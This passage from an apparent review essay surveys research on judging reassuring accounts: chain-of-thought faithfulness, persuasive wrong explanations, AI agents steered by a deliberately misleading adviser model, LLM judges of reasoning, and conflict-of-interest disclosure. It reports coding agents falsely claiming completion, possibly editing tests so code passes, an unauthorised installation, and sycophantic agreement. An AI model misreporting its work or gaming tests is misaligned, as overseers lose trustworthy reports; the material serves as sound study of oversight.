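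Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and extra time made no clear difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but these popular answers were right only about 40% of the time (Levy and colleagues give 42% in their abstract and 40% in their results). People did better with DeepSeek's reasoning, at 38%, than with Qwen's, at 21%. Qwen's figure is below chance, so its text may have drawn readers towards the wrong sentences, although only about 25 questions came from each model.

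These results are a good reason not to read a chain of thought as a list of what caused the model's answer. But deleting a sentence to see whether the answer changes can miss a real influence. The distance of James's sprints, for example, also appears in the problem, so the model could have used the sentence that repeats it and still reached the same answer without it. Some participants whose answers were marked wrong may therefore have picked sentences that the model did use.

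The experiment also can't show whether people notice false conclusions, because the models solved every problem correctly. A reader could fail this test and still catch a mistake in the arithmetic.

### When the answer is wrong

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, say that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong. The two experiments they cite both used arguments that researchers had asked a model to write, not a model's own explanations of its mistakes.

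For *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations. Some were ordinary explanations of right answers. For the others, the researchers had a model write a convincing case for a wrong answer, varying the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Participants reported almost the same trust in both. They were most vulnerable to misleading explanations that resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Misleading explanations worked better on harder tasks, and better in medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

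Equal trust suggests that participants could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart. It doesn't show that the explanations made the wrong answers more believable, because people might have trusted those answers just as much with no explanation.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The argument against "bedroom" was that many people share one. Participants gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers compared these with ratings from other people who had seen no arguments. The table averages the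 results for the two sets of questions.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Right answers still seemed more plausible than wrong ones, but every kind of argument narrowed the gap. People could answer these questions well without help, and the arguments gave them no new facts. Arguing for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong but less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can imply that it is merely plausible. This resembles the weak evidence effect described earlier.

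Users are more likely to meet mistakes that the model made by itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could spot such mistakes in DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, so that participants could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Participants were in five groups of 25, and what appeared alongside the answers differed between groups. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the paper's accuracy measures.

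| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this well, because people who read the full chain of thought made just as many correct judgments. They also say that chains of thought and one-sided arguments create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. With so few participants, all these differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

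The overall level of accuracy is clearer, with a $d'$ between about 0.2 and 0.6, not far above the 0.24 found in lie-detection experiments. So when people can't check an AI's answer, its explanation seems to give them little help in deciding whether to believe it.

Two-sided arguments worked best for helping people reject wrong answers to the exam questions, but they narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers to the common-sense questions. Hearing an objection may help someone who has no idea of the answer, but it may only make someone who already knows the answer less sure.

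### Does an AI seem to have a motive?

Training can slant an AI's account even if the system has no motives, as discussed in the previous section. But a user may see no reason to discount what a chatbot says, because it doesn't earn commissions or risk being sued. That reasoning would be sensible with a human source, such as the pathologist from another hospital.

Suppose a user trusts a coding agent's claim to have read every file as much as the government inspector's word in the chemical leak example, with a likelihood ratio of 9. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tasks, agents completed 32% of reviews. Starting from that rate, the user would be 81% sure that the review was complete. As the previous section showed, the claim justifies no more than 47% confidence, even though the user is right that the agent has nothing to gain.

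An AI's maker can also have interests, for example if it earns more when users enjoy the answers and come back. Herrewijnen and colleagues name flattery as one reason models' explanations seem so plausible. Models tend to agree with users, and users may more readily accept explanations that match their existing beliefs.

Users can probably recognise open praise. Fan and colleagues tested explanations in several styles, including flattering and sympathetic ones, and found that neutral explanations that sounded like an expert's were the most misleading. Agreement is harder to recognise as flattery, because people see agreement with their beliefs as a sign of good judgment. People tend to see bias in those who disagree with them. If they judge AI systems the same way, they will think a system is objective when it agrees with them and biased when it doesn't.

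Suppose the wife asks a chatbot, "The surgeon says nobody could have caught the leak sooner. That's right, isn't it?" and the brother asks it whether the hospital is hiding a mistake. If it agrees with both, each may feel that a source with no stake in the matter has confirmed their view. But if the chatbot would agree with the wife whatever had happened, its agreement gives her no evidence that the surgeon is right.

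People don't always trust AI, though. Participants in the exam experiment who saw no explanation accepted 57% of the AI's answers, when half were right. People in lie-detection experiments judge the same share of strangers' statements to be true. Fan's participants trusted the AI less after repeatedly catching misleading explanations, and more again after a run of good ones. Older and highly educated participants were more sceptical, and a minority trusted AI less at the end of the study than at the start.

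This scepticism may have little to do with motives. Psychologists distinguish doubts about whether a source is competent from doubts about whether it is well-meaning, and a person who catches an AI in a mistake may doubt only its competence. The difference affects which reports a user should doubt. If an agent's errors are random, a user should doubt "I read every file" and "I skipped four files" about equally, but if training favours reports that sound finished, the user should doubt the first much more. To find out whether people do this, researchers would have to vary what the AI or its maker gains, as the experiments on credit card advice did with human advisers.

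### AI systems as readers of interested advice

People also use AI systems to read other people's claims, for example when they ask which product to buy. The system then has to allow for the motives behind those claims. Wu and colleagues gave ten AI models imaginary advice about credit cards, houses and prescriptions that human participants had also judged. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with the participants' ratings (.94) and with a rational model of advice (.91). Three models that reason at length before answering followed the rational model less closely, with correlations from .33 to .72.

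The researchers then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three of the models rated how good the product was, how trustworthy the channel was, and how much the channel gained from the deal. If a model allowed for motives as the theory requires, its product rating would follow from the other two ratings, but it hardly did, with correlations between −.01 and .19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between .03 and .31. Even with this instruction, the models mostly did worse on longer segments, perhaps because the other details interfered.

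The researchers measured only whether a model's ratings were consistent with each other, so a low correlation doesn't mean that the model misjudged the products. Its ratings might also reasonably depend on something the theory leaves out, such as whether the presenter seemed to know the product. The researchers didn't have people judge the advertisements, which people may find difficult too. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones could do better.

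*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, as agents that received advice from another model, GPT-5. The agents looked for a safe download among websites carrying viruses, chose the best deal from listings that included a scam, or picked the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead, but the agents were told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

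Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice lowered it to about 31%. Yet when asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the models gave bad suggestions an average of −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The models could often tell that a suggestion was harmful but, like Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers, they did not reliably make that judgment before acting.

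The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other was a program that asks the model three separate questions: what the adviser wants it to do, how good that action is, and what it would have done without advice. The program then updates its trust in the adviser, $\lambda$, by

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+0.5\,|v|\,(P-\lambda)$$

where $v$ is the rating of the suggested action and $P$ is the chance that the adviser is helpful, given that rating. If the suggestion differs from the model's own choice, the program follows it only when $\lambda$ is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice.

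The next table combines the average results that Robinson and colleagues report. Its last column assumes that good and bad advisers are equally common.

| | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Program | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The warning made the agents more suspicious but hardly more successful overall. The program did better, but no better than having no adviser. The program's trust score starts at 0.5, and a typical good suggestion, rated 0.54, raises it only to about 0.57. The agent's own success rate is usually higher than that, so the program ignores the suggestion. Two of the three tasks involved only one decision, so an honest adviser had no chance to earn more trust. The program might be more useful over a longer series of decisions. These results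 come from only 24 tasks.

### AI systems as judges of reasoning

A person who can't follow an AI's reasoning might ask another AI to check it. Palta's group also collected plausibility ratings from 17 language models, and found that arguments for wrong answers influenced the models more than they influenced people. The arguments raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and people's ratings by about 0.5.

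Models do better when the reasoning contains a definite mistake. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to maths problems in which human reviewers had approved every step, and had a model replace one step in each with a version that sounded right but did not follow from the earlier steps. Three other models then judged whether that step was sound, given only the steps before it. In a harder test, they had to find the mistake in the whole solution. Both tests also included the original solutions, to measure false alarms.

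| Judge | Bad steps caught | Good steps flagged | $d'$ | Altered solutions flagged | Original solutions flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 2.1 | 89% | 55% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 2.2 | 88% | 49% | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 2.7 | 94% | 40% | 1.8 |

The judges accepted between 5% and 17% of the bad steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, but it also flagged the most good ones. Its $d'$ is almost the same as GPT-4.1's, so the two differ mainly in how readily they flag steps, like the suspicious and trusting judges in the first section. All three did worse with whole solutions. They flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions with no errors, and they identified the exact bad step in only 56% to 68% of the solutions that had one.

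These scores are much higher than people's on the exam questions, but the comparison isn't fair to people. The models could probably do much of the maths themselves, while Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't solve the problems. Mittal and Arike also use "faithful" to mean that the steps are logical and complete. A solution could meet that standard and still be a rationalization of an answer the model got some other way.

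The judges were worst at noticing omissions. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. The average score was about 3 even when the most steps were missing. They compared these scores with reference scores from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps but was also one of the judges, so the standard is not independent. Still, a score of 3 is hard to justify when most of the middle steps are missing. A developer who asks a second model to check an agent's report may therefore be more likely to hear about a false statement than about files the agent didn't mention.

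## What makes people better judges of reassuring accounts?

Asking a second model to check a report is a new way to help people judge reassuring accounts. Older methods include making people who give accounts disclose their interests, warning listeners about bias, and sending in an independent investigator. A method improves judgment only if people reject more false accounts without also rejecting more true ones.

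### Disclosing the teller's interests

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by requiring advisers to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. Estimators earned more for closer guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group, estimators saw a note in large print under the suggestion, saying that the adviser gained from high guesses.

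The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of guesses | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested values $7.10 above what they privately thought the jar was worth when their interest was disclosed, compared with $3.32 when it wasn't. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators moved further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but the difference could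 be due to chance and was too small to make up for the extra exaggeration.

The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice pushed their guesses back up. Individual guesses were further from the truth. Because of this underestimation, an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could also end up with a worse guess.

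Cain and his co-authors therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using local houses because participants could judge their prices better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. Like the original researchers, she found that it had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the people they advise worse off.

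Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can gain a bad reputation or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that advisers in those experiments often gave numbers they knew to be impossible, so it was easy to catch them lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection matters for accounts of accidents. Nobody can check a surgeon's explanation the way they can check a number of coins, and a surgeon who sincerely blames bad luck isn't lying, so there is no lie to punish.

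Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pushed to follow advice they had come to distrust, because refusing it would look like an accusation. They gave in less when they could decide out of the adviser's sight.

Some readers hardly react to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing a drug company's funding of a trial made no clear difference to how reliable they found its results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a similar trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

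Disclosure may do more good by encouraging advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) quotes researchers who found that it can work if it leads professionals to avoid conflicts so that they can truthfully say they have none. If the person giving an account still has a conflict, disclosing it gives people a reason to doubt the account but no way to tell whether it is false.

### Warning people about the slant

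People may not be able to use a warning about which way an account is biased. In an unpublished experiment described by Cain, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

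Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Counteracting Narratives*, tested warnings with whole articles. They chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, the release of genetically modified mosquitoes to reduce disease. Liu (2021), in *Interdependent individuals*, reports an early version with 716 people. Participants read one or both of two articles about the same trial in Brazil. One article called the trial a huge success that had cut the local mosquito population by 90%, while the other said that almost 10% of the mosquitoes had remained active. Participants who read only one knew that it was slanted, in which direction, and that they had received it at random.

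Readers still moved towards the view of the article they had read, although they knew that such articles could influence people. When they guessed how others would divide a $100 donation between an organisation that favoured the mosquitoes and one that opposed them, they expected readers of the other article to differ from people who had read both, and they overestimated the difference.

Liu and Zhang then offered participants eight short arguments, four on each side. Most people chose equal numbers from each side, so they weren't avoiding disagreement. But reading the arguments did little to undo the first article's influence, partly because people found arguments that agreed with it more convincing. In the published study, the results were similar when the arguments came two weeks later, and only the full opposing article removed the effect.

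LMU Munich's *Counteracting Narratives* (2026), an interview with Zhang, concludes that people need the full story from both sides early on. The opposing article may have worked because it reinterpreted the same trial, whereas many of the short arguments were about modified mosquitoes in general. The article was also longer, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The two articles may also have given readers slightly different information. The favourable one states as fact that earlier research showed the inserted gene disappearing from the wild population, while the unfavourable one attributes this claim to the company, which it says has a lot at stake. A careful reader could reasonably learn something different from each. Whether a technology goes "too far" has no correct answer, so although the experiment shows that a warning doesn't remove a slant, it can't show whether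 a warning helps people recognise a false account.

### Considering the opposite

The weakness of telling people to be fair is that most of them think they already are. Paying people to be accurate mostly failed to reduce wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried a more specific instruction than to be fair. They argued that people often misjudge evidence because they don't think about possibilities that conflict with their current view.

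In two experiments, with about 150 participants in total, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair as possible did. The first experiment used studies of the death penalty, and readers had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its methods had produced the opposite result. The second examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

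Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later tested the method on experts who had to estimate a value after hearing a suggested figure. The figure influenced them less when they listed reasons why it was wrong. This is more encouraging than the result of Cain's warnings, perhaps because the experts had to give specific reasons and knew enough to find some.

The wife could test the neighbour's story about her uncle by asking herself whether she would have believed it if it had counted against the surgeon.

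These experiments measured bias, but removing bias doesn't always make a person more accurate. Someone whose confidence in a true account drops from 90% to 70% after considering the opposite has become less accurate. Two-sided arguments had a similar effect in Palta and colleagues' experiment with easy questions. Considering the opposite probably helps most when a person has looked for reasons on only one side.

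### Setting the standard first

Before hearing an account, people can also decide how much evidence they would need to believe it, so that they don't demand less if the account is welcome.

We can estimate the benefit with the invented judges from the first section. Suppose half of welcome accounts and half of unwelcome ones are true, and a woman has a $d'$ of 1. If she treats welcome accounts as the trusting judge would and unwelcome ones as the suspicious judge would, she is right 67% of the time. If she uses one standard halfway between theirs, she is right 69% of the time. The improvement is small because her ability to read the evidence hasn't changed. She accepts fewer false welcome accounts, 31% instead of 50%, but also fewer true ones, 69% instead of 84%.

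It is less certain whether people can hold themselves to such a standard. The students in Dunning's study rated themselves less highly only when they had to use someone else's criteria, so it may help to let another person set the standard, or to make it too specific to reinterpret. For example, "I'll believe the surgeon if the record shows that she tested the join and found no leak" is harder to reinterpret than "I'll believe the surgeon if the explanation is reasonable."

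Researchers also set a standard in advance when they register their plans before an experiment. Liu and Zhang did this, and Liu's thesis reports that four of its six hypotheses failed, including the prediction that people would mostly choose arguments they agreed with. A public plan makes it harder to present a failed prediction as a success. For ordinary people who hear reassuring accounts, though, the case for setting a standard first rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

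### Changing who investigates

People would need less skill at judging accounts if fewer false ones reached them. The best evidence that an institution can reduce false accounts comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

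For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution. Even readers who knew nothing about auditing now had better reason to trust a report that a plant complied.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to independence and how much to the risk of being caught. But it does show that hiring an outsider isn't enough, since the dishonest auditors were outsiders too. If a hospital chooses and pays the expert who reviews the surgeon's work, and may hire that expert again, it is using the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

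Original records also help, because they let people check an account for themselves. In the lie-detection experiments, judges who had background facts to compare with a speaker's statements did much better. Records are most useful against claims they can contradict, such as "the join tested sound", and less useful against interpretations. Investors in Barron and Fries's study were misled even though they had the full results.

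A rival account of the same facts is the more direct remedy for a misleading interpretation. The mosquito experiment supports this, since the opposing article succeeded where separate arguments had failed. A hospital could ask a second surgeon to use the same record to write the strongest case that the leak was preventable, and give the family both accounts together. This would probably correct a one-sided view, but the truth may not lie halfway between the two accounts. A persuasive rival will make people doubt the first account even if it is true, so the family would still need a fact that could decide between them.

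An independent investigator with access to the records could look for that fact, so the combination seems better than any one of these remedies alone. That conclusion also rests mostly on argument. Graham and colleagues (2025), writing about conflicts of interest in research, say that policies other than disclosure still need evaluation.

### Four questions for any account

A hearer without an investigator can still ask:

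1. Would the teller have said this if it were false?
2. What else fits the same facts?
3. Which detail can someone with no stake check?
4. What should we see next if it is true?

Suppose a tenant's carbon monoxide alarm goes off on a cold night. She turns off the boiler, opens the windows and goes outside, and the alarm is silent when she returns. Her landlord tells her that the battery was low and the boiler is fine.

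A landlord who would have to pay for a new boiler might say the old one is safe whether or not it leaks, so his assurance is only weak evidence.

A leaking boiler would also have set off the alarm, and it better explains why the alarm stopped, because fresh air doesn't recharge a battery. But low batteries are much more common than leaking boilers, so the landlord could still be right.

A gas engineer can measure whether the boiler gives off carbon monoxide. The tenant should try to choose the engineer herself, or at least find one who doesn't depend on the landlord for work. She can also have the battery tested, but a low battery wouldn't rule out a leak.

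If the landlord is right, an alarm with a new battery should stay silent while the boiler runs. The tenant shouldn't test this by sleeping with the boiler on, since a mistake could kill her. She can leave it off until the engineer has tested it. If the landlord was telling the truth, she will have had a cold night or two unnecessarily.

The same questions apply to an AI agent's report that a task is done. Suppose a coding agent says it has fixed a fault that made an online shop charge some customers twice, and that all the tests pass. Agents often made false claims of completion in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, so the agent might well say this even if the fault remained. The tests would still pass with the fault in place if none covered double charges, or if the agent had changed a test to suit its code.

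A developer can run the original tests on a copy the agent couldn't edit, and compare the report with the log of what the agent did. Questioning the agent is a weaker check because it may give a different story, as the laboratory agent did after its unauthorised installation. The payment company's records would be better, since neither the agent nor a developer in a hurry to finish wrote them.

If the repair worked, a test purchase that used to produce two charges should now produce one. The developer should also make the same purchase on the old version. If that also produces only one charge, the test gives the same result with or without the repair, so the developer needs a different test.
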